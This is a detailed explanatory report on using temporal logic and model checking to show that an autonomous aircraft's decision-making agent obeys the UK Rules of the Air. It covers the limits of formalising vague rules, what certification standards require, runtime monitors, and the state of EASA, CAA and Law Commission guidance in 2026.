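The formula requires the Executive to give the order to taxi in the very next step. In the published plans, the Executive first requests a fuel reading, then its position, then a taxi route, and gives the order only when it has all three, so it would fail even if the three replies took a fraction of a second. The formula also requires the order when another aircraft is blocking the only taxiway. It does not cover the movement that follows, so an Executive that gave the order promptly would pass even if its own aircraft then took five minutes to move.

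The other suggestion is a real-time logic, which can state a deadline. Webster and colleagues illustrate the notation with five seconds:

□(landed ⇒ ◇≤5s clear)

Here *clear* means that the aircraft has left the landing area, so the formula covers the movement, but its five-second limit is far too short. An aircraft that touches down at 60 knots and slows by 5 feet per second each second needs about 20 seconds and 1,000 feet to stop. With a 60-second limit, the aircraft could stop beside an open taxiway after 20 seconds, wait for half a minute, and still pass. Any fixed limit will be too short for some landings and too long for others. An aircraft that cannot leave because the taxiway is blocked also violates this formula.

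Both suggested formulas replace "as soon as it is possible" with a fixed deadline, and neither specifies what is possible. Even "in the next state" is a fixed deadline. *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system* (Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic in which every temporal operator has a first and a last time step. This logic has no next-state operator, because "in the next state" is the same as "from step 1 to step 1".

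A better formula would start the clock only when the aircraft can leave:

□((landed ∧ exitOpen ∧ ¬authorisedToStay) ⇒ ◇≤5s leaving)

The proposition *authorisedToStay* represents rule 14(5), which lets air traffic control authorise something else. Webster and colleagues leave this exception out of their quotation. An engineer could add the taxiways, speeds and other traffic that a model would need to check the formula, but would still have to define *exitOpen*. If a pilot could reach the first taxiway by braking hard or the second by braking gently, the rule does not specify which is the first possible exit.

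### Can a stronger logic define "possible"?

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reviews several logics that can express more than the one used at Liverpool. Linear temporal logic describes one run at a time, so it cannot state that a robot always *could* reach a certain room. Computation tree logic can, because its formulas can refer to "at least one" of the ways a run might continue.

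They also discuss requirements that compare runs with each other, such as a requirement that a robot reach its destination in the fewest possible steps. A record of one journey shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter route existed. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty and have developed logics for it. "As soon as it is possible" looks like a hyperproperty too. A record of one landing might show that the aircraft was clear after 70 seconds, but not whether it could have been clear sooner.

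These logics would not be enough by themselves, because the result depends on which runs the model contains. The robot in the example can move to any neighbouring square, so its runs include every route it could take. When AJPF checks the Executive, the runs include only what the Executive's program does. If the program always waited for a minute before leaving the runway, no run would be faster, and the comparison would not reveal the delay. The engineer would need a second model of everything the aircraft could physically do. Even then, the fastest exit might involve braking hard enough to burst a tyre, which the drafters surely did not want.

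The landing rule has all three problems. Better logics and models can narrow the question to how quickly the law requires the aircraft to act, but a person has to answer it.

### Reasonable effort

The weather rule, rule 7(3), depends on the forecasts that it is "reasonably practicable for the commander of the aircraft to obtain". The 2014 formula omits this condition and refers only to the Executive's beliefs about visibility and cloud. An Executive that never requested a forecast would have no such beliefs, so the left-hand side of the formula would be false and the aircraft could depart. The rule would not excuse a human commander who could have phoned for a forecast but didn't.

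An additional formula could require the Executive to request a forecast before it taxies. Specifying when the Executive may stop trying is harder. An operator could write "three attempts in ten minutes" into its operations manual, and a model checker that handles time could verify that the Executive makes those attempts. But this would be the operator's interpretation of "reasonably practicable", and a court might disagree.

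Carmakers have the same difficulty formalizing the "reasonable care" that drivers must take. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed replacing the phrase with five rules, including "Do not cut-in recklessly" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken", and defined the terms mathematically, for example by specifying a minimum safe distance between vehicles. According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics objected that these rules focus on keeping the car from *causing* accidents rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. The meaning of reasonable care also changes with social norms, so a formula that is right today may be wrong in twenty years even if the law stays the same.

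### What the pilot knows and ought to know

Rule 12, on turns near an aerodrome, applies if the commander "knows, or ought reasonably to know" that the aerodrome is there. The belief operator handles the first half of that condition well. It fits rule 13(4) even better, under which a commander who "is aware" that another aircraft is making an emergency landing must give way. That duty depends on awareness, so belief is the right condition for the formula to test. The taxi rule, however, requires the aircraft to actually have a clearance, not just believe it has one.

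"Ought reasonably to know" concerns a belief that should be in the database but isn't. The 2011 left-turn formula uses B(exec, nearAerodrome), so an Executive with an old chart could turn right beside an aerodrome that opened last year and still satisfy the formula. A researcher could replace "ought reasonably to know" with "is on the current official chart" and add the chart to the environment model. This change would cover most cases, but not an uncharted airstrip with its runway and windsock in plain view.

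Rule 12 also refers to the intentions of other pilots, since the traffic pattern is the one formed by aircraft "intending to land". The main difficulty is getting the agent's belief about those intentions right, rather than expressing it in logic. Webster and colleagues point out that a BDI agent can even hold beliefs about beliefs, for example that air traffic control believes the aircraft is taxiing. For the intruder that dropped its left wing, the researchers rewrote the sensor unit to report the other pilot's apparent intention, which again left the judgement to the sensor.

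Expectations can be harder to formalize than intentions because people often don't write them down. Hammer and colleagues, who wrote requirements for a drone traffic management system, note that human controllers rely on unstated assumptions, for example that two aircraft's flight plans should never overlap unsafely. In an automated system, someone has to notice such an assumption before writing a formula for it.

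### "Told otherwise" and other exceptions

The 2011 left-turn formula uses one proposition, *toldOtherwise*, for everything that could justify a right turn near an aerodrome, including the pattern of other traffic.

The umbrella proposition makes the exception to the left-turn rule wider than it is in Rule 12, which makes exceptions only for ground signals and authorisation from air traffic control. Rule 12 separately requires an aircraft to conform to the traffic pattern or keep clear of it, and the word "and" joins this duty to the one about left turns. If other aircraft are circling to the right without a signal or authorisation to do so, a literal reading requires the unmanned aircraft to keep clear of them. Under the formula, it could join them, because their turning right would count as an exception.

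Two propositions, one for ground signals and one for the controller's authorisation, would have matched the text more closely with little extra work. This exception is easy to formalize once the model includes both, because the rule lists everything that can trigger it.

Rule 14(1) is much harder to formalize. It requires aircraft to take off and land in the direction shown by ground signals, or into the wind if there are none, "unless good aviation practice demands otherwise". Nobody could list everything that good practice might demand. A programmer could add a proposition called *goodPracticeDemandsOtherwise*, but some other part of the system would have to determine when it is true.

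Webster and colleagues argue that many rules contain a similar unstated exception, so that "In situation A do B" really means "do B unless it is likely to lead to some serious problem". If they are right, even the head-on rule is open-ended, and a formula that always requires a right turn is stricter than the rule as pilots understand it.

### Competence

When pilots practise instrument flying with their view restricted, Rule 23 requires a safety pilot and, if the safety pilot cannot see well enough, "a competent observer" as well. An engineer could express the observer's field of vision as angles, but competence is harder to formalize. None of the 23 properties in the 2014 article covers this rule, which hardly applies to an aircraft with nobody on board.

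Other requirements for aircraft refer to a pilot with a certain level of skill. Sogokon and colleagues describe these as "not presently amenable to formalisation". A formula could contain the proposition *holdsLicence*, but a licence only records that an examiner judged the person competent. They make a similar point about the driving test, in which the examiner interprets the Highway Code and watches for violations of that interpretation.

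For an autonomous aircraft, a formula that assumes the program is competent would be circular, because the regulator wants evidence that the program can replace a competent pilot.

### Sixty rules in a master's thesis

In 2012, a Liverpool master's student named Liu put sixty Rules of the Air into linear temporal logic. Webster and colleagues report that Liu concentrated on writing the formulas and did not use them to verify an aircraft. They see the thesis as further evidence that this kind of logic suits the task.

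Sixty formulas would not necessarily cover nearly all of the Regulations, because many of the 64 numbered rules contain several separate duties.

One can write a formula for almost any rule by giving each difficult phrase its own proposition. For the landing rule, □(landed ⇒ clearsAsSoonAsPossible) is well-formed, but someone still has to decide when *clearsAsSoonAsPossible* is true. A better measure of progress would be how many of the sixty formulas use only propositions that an aircraft's sensors and databases could supply. Checking the formulas against a program would also have been useful, because a formula that a sensible program violates may contain a mistake.

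### Road and railway rules

Sogokon and colleagues describe how Rizaldi and colleagues formalized some German overtaking rules in the theorem prover Isabelle. One rule says that when a driver moves into the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". To formalize it, Rizaldi's team had to give "endangered" a precise meaning, a step they called "concretisation".

Like Carreño and colleagues' thresholds, this makes the judgement part of the specification. In the Liverpool studies, the sensor determines what counts as a danger, and a lawyer reading the formula would see only the word *intruderAircraft*. If the definition is in the specification, the researchers still have to make a judgement, but other people can check it. A lawyer could object, for example, that the definition allows too small a gap.

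Some official requirements need very little interpretation. The European Train Control System has one about a "train trip", which triggers the emergency brake. The brake command must remain in force until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. This translates almost word for word:

□(trip ⇒ ((brake U (stopped ∧ acknowledged)) ∨ □brake))

Each proposition is something the train's equipment can record. The drafters were specifying equipment, whereas the Rules of the Air were written for pilots, who could be expected to use their judgement.

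Aviation authorities can define the terms in their rules precisely. Carreño and colleagues note that the International Civil Aviation Organization's Rules of the Air define "overtaking" geometrically, although the US regulation leaves it undefined.

A precisely worded rule can still need a long formula. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The requirement is easy to understand, but its temporal logic formula is unwieldy. Dwyer and colleagues catalogued patterns for common requirements so that engineers need not work out each formula from scratch.

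### Translating rules automatically

Software can now do some of the translation. Engineers using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) write requirements in a restricted form of English in which every phrase has an exact meaning, and the tool turns them into temporal logic. By 2025, structured English could also express probabilities, as in the requirement about detecting runway intrusions. DeepSTL, which He and colleagues published in 2022, translates English requirements into signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and continuously changing quantities.

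In restricted English, an engineer cannot leave "as soon as it is possible" undefined and must knowingly choose a condition or a deadline. A program that accepts ordinary English, such as a large language model, may instead add a deadline that appears nowhere in the law, and the resulting formula may look as authoritative as a correct translation of the train rule.

Accuracy scores might not reveal this, because researchers usually calculate them by comparing the program's formulas with reference formulas that people have written. Most experts would write equivalent formulas for the train rule, so a high score would mean a lot. But two experienced pilots could reasonably write different formulas for the landing rule, and a program that matched one of them would only have reproduced that pilot's interpretation.

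Automatic translation could still save a lot of work on the clear rules. Hammer and colleagues, who evaluated 124 specifications for their drone traffic system, call writing requirements the biggest bottleneck in using formal methods. Their specifications include plain numerical conditions, such as whether an altitude is above 1,000 feet, which a program can translate without guessing what the author meant.

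## What the proof could contribute to certification

Even if a regulator accepts the team's formula for a rule and AJPF reports no violation, the result is only about the Executive's belief database. The regulator has to decide whether to certify an aircraft. Applying the result to the aircraft requires further claims, each with its own evidence.

### From an intruder in the sky to a turn

The 2014 collision formula begins with a belief that there is an intruder and ends with a belief that the aircraft is in its emergency-avoid phase. To say anything about the sky, it needs another formula at each end:

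- Sensor: □(intruder ⇒ ◇B(exec, intruderAircraft))
- Executive: □(B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))
- Planner and flight controls: □(B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) ⇒ ◇turnsRight)

*intruder* and *turnsRight* are facts about the world. If all three formulas hold, then whenever there is an intruder, the aircraft eventually turns right. AJPF proved the formula for the Executive, and Webster and colleagues assumed the other two.

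Even with a perfect sensor, the sensor formula would fail during take-off and approach, because the Executive does not poll the sensor then. True beliefs therefore depend partly on the program.

The chain also shows that a deadline for the whole response would depend on every component, because their delays add up. If the sensor reports within 2 seconds, the Executive responds within 3, and the planner and flight controls complete the turn within 15, the whole response takes up to 20 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 540 feet per second cover 10,800 feet between them in that time. A regulator would need a maximum delay for each component, and the studies give none for the Executive.

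For the taxi rule, the outer formulas are different:

- □(taxiing ⇒ B(exec, taxiing))
- □(B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))
- □(B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven) ⇒ clearance)

AJPF again proved the middle formula. The last one requires every recorded clearance to be real, whereas the collision rule requires the sensor to report every real intruder. A false alarm does not break the collision chain, and a clearance that never reaches the Executive only keeps the aircraft waiting. "The sensors are accurate" therefore covers two assumptions, which a manufacturer would have to test separately.

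The table gives the whole argument, including the formalization and the tools.

| Claim | Status in the studies | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the rule means | Assumption, with a short argument for each rule | Review by pilots and lawyers; deliberately planted faults |
| The program satisfies the formula | Proved by AJPF, for the modelled environment | The model checker's output |
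| The Executive's beliefs are true | Assumption | Sensor trials; tests of the radio link |
| The planner and flight controls carry out its decisions | Assumption, though the team flew some scenarios in a simulator | Conventional verification and flight tests |
| AJPF and the software beneath it are sound | Assumption | Tool qualification; a repeat of the check with another tool |

Strength in one row cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, with the 95% sensor from the 2011 experiment, even a flawless Executive would fail to respond to one head-on aircraft in twenty.

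### How much the researchers claimed

The researchers said in 2011 that conformity to the Rules would be one piece of evidence among others. The 2014 article calls the work a proof of concept and names three things a manufacturer might submit: the model checker's output, the checks with the distance model, and the comparison of that model with the flight simulator. Webster and colleagues write that this evidence "could be presented" to a regulator such as the CAA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but they do not report presenting it.

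They make a bolder claim when comparing their work with other formal studies of unmanned aircraft. They write that, unlike their own work, none of those studies used formal verification to establish that an autonomous system is "equivalent" to a human pilot, "even to a limited extent".

The CAA's three conditions for shared airspace were equivalence, safety and transparency. The proof contributes most to equivalence, especially if equivalence means being able to comply with the rules. But the Executive may manoeuvre where a human pilot with right of way would hold course, so for that encounter the proof shows that the Executive's response is consistent, but not that it is equivalent to the pilot's.

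The same behaviour could count against transparency, since another pilot might not expect the manoeuvre. On safety, the proof rules out some causes of accidents but gives no accident rate to compare with that of crewed aircraft.

### DO-178C and its formal-methods supplement

Certification also depends on how developers built the software. The main standard for this, DO-178C (2011), assigns each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D and none at level E. An Executive responsible for avoiding collisions would probably be at level A, unless an independent system could catch its mistakes.

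Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers have to link every system requirement to detailed software requirements, those to the code, and tests back to the requirements. They also need records of reviews, changes and known problems. AJPF's results could help establish that the program meets 23 requirements, which is a small part of this work.

At level A, developers must also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code, down to the individual conditions in each decision. But Gwendolen plans are input to an interpreter written in Java, so tests could exercise every line of the interpreter without running the plan for an approaching aircraft. A regulator would presumably want the tests to cover the plans as well as the interpreter.

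If the Executive flew in its present form, the interpreter and the Java virtual machine beneath it would fly too, and both would need assurance as airborne software. AJPF, however, runs the agent on JPF's special virtual machine, which would stay on the ground. The claim that the checked program is the one that flies is therefore true of the Gwendolen plans but not of all the software that executes them.

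DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis for some of the evidence that would otherwise come from reviews and tests. It requires notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The temporal formulas meet this requirement, although misprints in the published versions would need correcting.

The method must also be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. If programmers set JPF to ignore a variable that affects later decisions, it could treat a new state as one it had already checked and abandon a path that contains a violation. AJPF normally tests the formula only at the end of a reasoning cycle. Developers would have to justify both the choice of ignored variables and the timing of the tests.

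DO-333 also requires applicants to describe and justify their assumptions. The 2014 article describes many, including that the sensors are accurate and that the planner produces only permitted routes, but gives little evidence for them. This is reasonable for a proof of concept. In an application to a regulator, each assumption would become a requirement on another component, and somebody would be responsible for meeting it.

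If developers want to replace measurements of test coverage with formal analysis, they must also show that their set of requirements is complete. The 23 properties would fall well short of this. For example, none of them requires the aircraft to obtain clearance before taxiing to the ramp at its destination.

DO-333 still requires some tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about source code does not show that the program works on that hardware.

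### Qualifying the model checker

A faulty model checker could approve a faulty program. Developers therefore have to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it another way. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to do this and defines five qualification levels. The strictest apply to tools that could introduce an error into the airborne software. AJPF could only fail to detect an error, so it would need one of the two least demanding levels.

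At the lowest level, developers mainly have to specify what the tool should do in its intended use and show that it does. AJPF had not been through this process. The work would be considerable but not unthinkable for a research tool built on another research tool. A sensible start would be a library of small agents with known faults, including the planted error from 2011 and the missing fuel deletion from 2012.

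Exporting the state map to SPIN would not remove the need for qualification. SPIN would check the formula against a map that AJPF had built, so it could not find a violation on a path missing from that map.

Formal proof is already used in aviation. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how Airbus replaced some unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code at a time, with program proofs. Those proofs covered conventional avionics software with detailed specifications. An engineer who proves that such a function returns the right number does not also have to argue that the number represents good piloting.

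### Three layers instead of one list of rules

Some of the same researchers later tried to fill in the rest of the argument. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) divides the behaviour to be certified into three layers: low-level reactions and control, explicit rules, and broader principles for situations in which rules conflict or do not apply.

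In the Liverpool aircraft, the autopilot belongs to the reactions layer, the taxi rule to the rules layer, and the decision to turn left because the other aircraft is turning left to the principles layer. The 2014 list of 23 properties mixes properties from these layers with rules of good programming, such as deleting old fuel readings.

Separating the layers would help a regulator because each needs different evidence. Engineers already know how to certify an autopilot. Examiners know how to test knowledge of the rules, although they test people, not software. Nobody has an established procedure for approving a ranking of principles, and the framework does not supply the ranking. But the framework does make a disputed judgement harder to hide among formulas that look equally official.

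### Monitors that check the assumptions in flight

A monitor is a small program that checks a running system against a formula and reports any violation. It checks only the current flight, so it cannot establish that all other flights would be safe. But it can use real messages, whereas a model checker uses modelled ones.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) combine model checking with runtime monitoring in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. The engineer describes in a formal notation which sequences of messages the environment may produce. Software turns this description into an environment model for AJPF and a monitor for the running system. If the real environment produces a sequence that the description excludes, the monitor reports that the proof may no longer apply.

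The environment model might, for example, exclude intruders that vanish and reappear within a second. If a faulty sensor made an intruder flicker in this way, the Executive would be in a situation that AJPF had not checked. The monitor would detect the first flicker and could alert the remote pilot or switch to a simpler avoidance routine.

The monitor would not detect an aircraft that the sensor missed altogether, because a missed aircraft produces the same messages as an empty sky. To detect such an aircraft, the monitor needs a second source of information, such as a ground radar.

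Monitors also have trouble with ◇. No finite flight can refute a formula requiring clearance to arrive eventually, since it might always come later. If the formula requires clearance within ten minutes, a monitor can refute it once ten minutes pass without clearance. Hammer and colleagues' drone traffic system suits monitoring because its logic gives every temporal operator a first and last time step. Most of the Liverpool collision and diversion formulas would need deadlines before a monitor could be much use.

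Even with a deadline, the alarm may come too late. A monitor for □¬B(exec, separationUnsafe) would raise it when the aircraft were already less than 500 feet apart. To be useful, the monitor would have to predict the separation and leave enough time for a manoeuvre.

### An aircraft that renews its own certificate

A certificate describes an aircraft in a known condition, but sensors deteriorate and parts fail. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins, Webster, Jump, Patchett and others, 2018) proposes an architecture in which a system keeps checking whether it still meets its certification requirements. If its condition or surroundings change, the system can work out what it may still safely do.

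The 500-foot study suggests how this might work. Judging from its published figures, the simulated aircraft would probably begin to break the separation rule if its sensor range fell to about 14,300 feet. A self-certifying aircraft that measured a range of 15,000 feet could slow down, ask for more separation or return to base.

The agent could hardly rerun the original proof in flight, because AJPF took almost two hours to confirm the repaired fuel property and the aircraft might have landed by then. Engineers would have to calculate safe limits in advance or use a much faster check on a smaller model.

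The regulator would have to approve the procedure by which the aircraft decides that it is still fit to fly, rather than one fixed aircraft. That procedure relies on the aircraft's beliefs about itself, so if a sensor reported a range longer than its true one, the aircraft's certification could be renewed in error.

### When perception or decisions are learned

Many new detect-and-avoid sensors use neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise aircraft. A proof about the Executive still holds with these sensors. AJPF let the simulated sensor send alerts at arbitrary moments, so the proof covers both correct and mistaken alerts. Developers could retrain the network without repeating the check, provided it still sent the same kinds of message.

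A network usually produces a score, and somebody must decide how high the score has to be before it becomes a belief. If the network is 70% confident that it sees an aircraft, *intruderAircraft* enters the database with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 90%. The collision formula would hold in both cases, even though the choice of threshold might affect the other pilot's safety more than anything AJPF checked.

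The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains in a conference paper why conventional assurance is difficult to apply to learned models. Developers of ordinary software break a requirement down into smaller ones until each corresponds to some code. A learned model's behaviour depends on its data and training, so it is hard to describe fully in this way. A Gwendolen plan is much easier to trace because an engineer can point to the line that makes the Executive enter its emergency-avoid phase.

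If the decisions are learned, AJPF has no plans to search and the belief formulas have no database to refer to. Researchers can still prove facts about a network's inputs and outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) did this for small networks designed to replace the large advice tables of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a proof can show that the network never gives a certain kind of advice in a certain region, but it does not identify the goal behind the advice.

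Alternatively, an explicit agent can supervise the learned component, permitting an action the network proposes only if that action satisfies the rules. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft, with a monitor and a trusted backup for a complex function. The proof then covers the supervisor, and certification requires little proof about the network.

This works well for taxiing. If the network commands a move without clearance, the supervisor blocks it and the aircraft stays where it is. Blocking a bad avoidance manoeuvre in the air is less useful because the aircraft can't stop. The supervisor needs to supply its own manoeuvre early enough to work, which requires the kind of evidence about distance and time that the Liverpool studies had for only one encounter.

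### European guidance in 2026

EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels. At level 0, AI processes information without any link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a human, and at level 2 it acts under human oversight. At level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The agency published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes them as a generic framework, to be followed by a second proposal for particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The second proposal had not yet been published.

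Guidance for an agent like the Executive is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper in June that adds level 3 and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and consulted on it until 12 August. A concept paper is a step towards rules, so nobody can certify an aircraft against it.

The Executive may not count as AI. A blog summary of the draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from a traditional program, whose rules are all written by hand and fully traceable. In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a body of knowledge. Gwendolen has a reasoning engine, but the published plans mostly match messages with responses that a programmer wrote in full. On that description, the Executive is closer to a traditional program, while the Ethan agent, which uses a ranking to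 compare newly supplied plans, is closer to symbolic AI.

If EASA treated the Executive as traditional software, DO-178C and DO-333 would apply without any new AI rules. That would be a practical advantage of an explicit agent over a learned one.

According to mefby, the draft also allows for something like a monitor: at the highest level of automation, an independent "operational oversight system" could do the watching that a human would otherwise do. Verified formulas about the Rules of the Air would be a natural starting point for such a system, although somebody would still have to show that it receives true information.

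Standards for learned components are also unfinished. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on them since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish ED-324/ARP6983, a development and assurance standard for machine learning, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The date on EUROCAE's working-group page had been 31 December 2026.

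EASA's position on tools may matter for translating rules into formulas. An AI-based tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. EASA says developers who rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. A language model could therefore be acceptable much sooner if experts examine each formula it drafts than if its formulas go straight to the model checker.

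### UK guidance in 2026

The UK has left EASA and has no equivalent set of AI rules. In the CAA's *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter to three ministers, the authority's chair made AI a strategic priority for 2026/27 and promised initial regulatory guidance early in 2027. The CAA plans to apply existing rules according to the outcomes they require, with extra guidance for AI. It has two programmes for the year, one to map where the industry uses AI and one to look for gaps and overlaps in the rules that apply to AI.

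An applicant in December 2026 would therefore find a regulator willing to discuss a proof about an explicit agent, but no published UK guidance on what such a proof should contain.

The more basic obstacle, unrelated to AI, is that the UK has no certification specifications for unmanned aircraft, according to the summary of *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission's final report on uncrewed flight. These specifications are the technical standards a regulator uses to judge whether a design is airworthy. The law instead applies the "applicable" parts of three existing airworthiness regulations, without making clear which parts those are. The Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, concludes that it is not possible to certify an unmanned aircraft's initial airworthiness.

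So the Liverpool researchers were preparing evidence for an examination that, more than a decade later, still had no syllabus.

International standards may supply one, although those due to apply from 26 November 2026 concern aircraft with a remote pilot. They include an amendment to the Chicago Convention's annex on airworthiness, and standards for operating such aircraft that cover detect and avoid and the loss of the radio link. The Law Commission understood that the UK intended to adopt the airworthiness provisions and therefore recommended no further reform on that point.

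Operators can fly without a type certificate in the "specific" category, where the CAA authorises an operation after assessing its risks. The law already allows autonomous flights in this category. An operator could submit a model-checking result as part of the risk assessment. This may be a more realistic first use than the type certificate the researchers had in mind, because the CAA decides case by case which rules of the air apply. The formulas would have to cover a short list of rules for one operation instead of the whole work of a pilot.

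### Is the Executive's aircraft autonomous in law?

The 2014 article calls its virtual aircraft fully autonomous. It also assumes that a remote pilot can take control "at any point".

In UK law these descriptions conflict. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Someone who watches an aircraft fly itself and can change its course at any time is a remote pilot, even if they never touch the controls. The Law Commission recommends keeping this definition. It also considered creating a "flight supervisor" role for someone who oversees several automated aircraft, but concluded that this person would already be a remote pilot because they could override the aircraft.

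With the override, the Executive's aircraft is remotely piloted, even though the software decides when to taxi, which route to accept and when to avoid an intruder.

The lost link is harder to classify. During the outage the aircraft is autonomous in the engineering sense, and a literal reading of the UK definition suggests the same. However, under EASA's guidance on the European regulation from which the UK definition comes, a phase of flight does not count as autonomous merely because the link has failed. EASA's reading seems better, since otherwise a few seconds of interference could change who is legally responsible for the aircraft.

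The Law Commission found that the regulation does not mention flights planned to switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases. If the government decides to permit them, the Commission recommends rules on when control may be transferred and who is responsible before, during and after the transfer.

The classification exposes a gap in the proof. The aircraft is remotely piloted because of the override, but the Executive has no subsystem through which a pilot could use it. None of the seven subsystems carries the pilot's commands, and none of the published properties covers a takeover. Suppose the pilot takes control during the cruise, begins an approach and then hands the aircraft back. If the Executive still believes it is cruising, it may select plans for the wrong phase of flight. A formula could require it to update its flight phase before it acts again:

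□(controlReturned ⇒ (¬act U phaseUpdated))

Here *act* stands for any command to the aircraft, and the formula also requires the update to happen eventually. To check the formula, the team would have to add the pilot's messages to the environment model. Webster and colleagues say that future work must study the effect of introducing a pilot.

### Who has the pilot's duties?

The Liverpool argument was that the software should obey the Rules because it replaces the pilot. A remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot who can be held legally responsible. The Law Commission recommends that where the rules of the air apply to unmanned aircraft, "pilot" and "pilot-in-command" should include the remote pilot. On commercial flights, the remote pilot should have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander.

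A proof about the Executive would then be evidence that the pilot has a reliable assistant. This is a weaker claim than equivalence to a pilot, but a regulator may find it easier to accept because a human remains responsible for decisions the program cannot make.

The proof becomes more valuable if one person supervises several aircraft. No specific law forbids this outside the lowest-risk category, and the Commission recommends clarifying that one remote pilot may fly many aircraft if the CAA authorises it. A pilot with ten aircraft cannot give full attention to ten head-on encounters at once, so the pilot's compliance with the Rules depends more on the software as the number of aircraft increases.

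For truly autonomous flights, the Commission would turn some of the pilot's duties into requirements on the machine. Current law tells the operator to allocate duties such as avoiding collisions, but with no remote pilot there may be nobody suitable to receive them. The Law Commission recommends instead that an operator in the specific category must use an aircraft that can itself do the following:

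- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation;
- avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft, and discontinue the flight if continuing may endanger others;
- comply with the limits in designated zones;
- follow the operator's procedures;
- stay away from emergency response work unless it has permission to be there.

This is close to the Liverpool researchers' 2011 proposal to use the pilot's duties as design requirements. Several of the items correspond to formulas of theirs. Permission to enter an emergency area has the same form as the taxi rule, and the properties about closed airspace would be a starting point for designated zones.

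The duty to discontinue a flight fits less well, because under Property 15 the Executive cannot give up its goal until it believes the mission is complete.

The recommendation also concerns what the aircraft can do, not what its agent believes. To show that an aircraft can avoid any risk of collision, a manufacturer would need evidence for every step from the sensor reading to the turn.

### Are the rules themselves good enough?

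The Law Commission finds the present rules of the air adequate in the short term. The law applies them to unmanned aircraft only as far as they are relevant, and the CAA decides which rules are relevant to each operation. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight take place in temporary reserved areas, where an air traffic service manages who else may enter. This is a halfway stage between closed airspace and ordinary sharing. *UK Plans for BVLOS Drone Airspace Sharing* (Ryan, July 2026) describes a concept that would reduce the reliance on restricted areas.

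"Adequate" therefore means adequate for a small number of supervised flights in managed airspace. One reason the Law Commission gives is that the more fundamental problems arise with autonomous flight, which it does not expect in the medium term. It acknowledges that some rules would translate fairly easily to automated systems, but many depend on human judgement, a pilot's discretion or spoken communication.

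Researchers met the same contrast when they tried to formalize the taxi rule and the rule about moving clear of the landing area.

The Commission recommends a forum in which regulators, companies and other airspace users would consider how the rules should apply to unmanned and autonomous aircraft. It could discuss how many degrees off the nose still count as head-on, or when an aircraft may do something other than turn right. The forum could not change the law, but an agreed interpretation would give programmers a better standard than their own reading of the rules.

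The Law Commission considers the existing certification framework sufficient for less advanced AI systems. It expects no approvals of the most advanced systems for at least a decade and makes no recommendation about them. AI has often progressed faster than forecast, so the CAA may need to decide how to assess these systems sooner than that.

### The report's date and the government's response

The summary gives two publication dates for the report, 14 April and 20 May 2026. The Law Commission's project page, *Aviation autonomy*, confirms that it came out on 20 May. The April date is probably left over from an earlier plan, because another paragraph of the summary still says that the report "will be published in April 2026".

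The Secretary of State was due to give an interim response within six months, by 20 November 2026, and a full response within a year. No interim response is known to have appeared by early December. Some of the definitions and duties described above, such as the definition of a remote pilot, are already law, but others, such as the list of things an autonomous aircraft must be able to do, will remain proposals until ministers act.

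### Has a regulator accepted such a proof?

No regulator is publicly known to have accepted a model-checking proof that an agent program obeys the Rules of the Air. Manufacturers and regulators keep most certification evidence confidential, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that none exists. But no UK type certificate was available for an autonomous aircraft when the Law Commission reported, and the Liverpool Executive flew only in simulation.

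A first application would probably be narrower in scope than the 2014 article envisaged. It might concern a remotely piloted aircraft in the specific category, with an explicit program that handles taxi clearances or a lost link. The operator could submit formulas reviewed by experienced pilots, the output of a qualified model checker, and separate test results for the sensors and flight controls. The CAA could then judge the proof on what it can show, which is whether the program makes the right decision when its information is correct.
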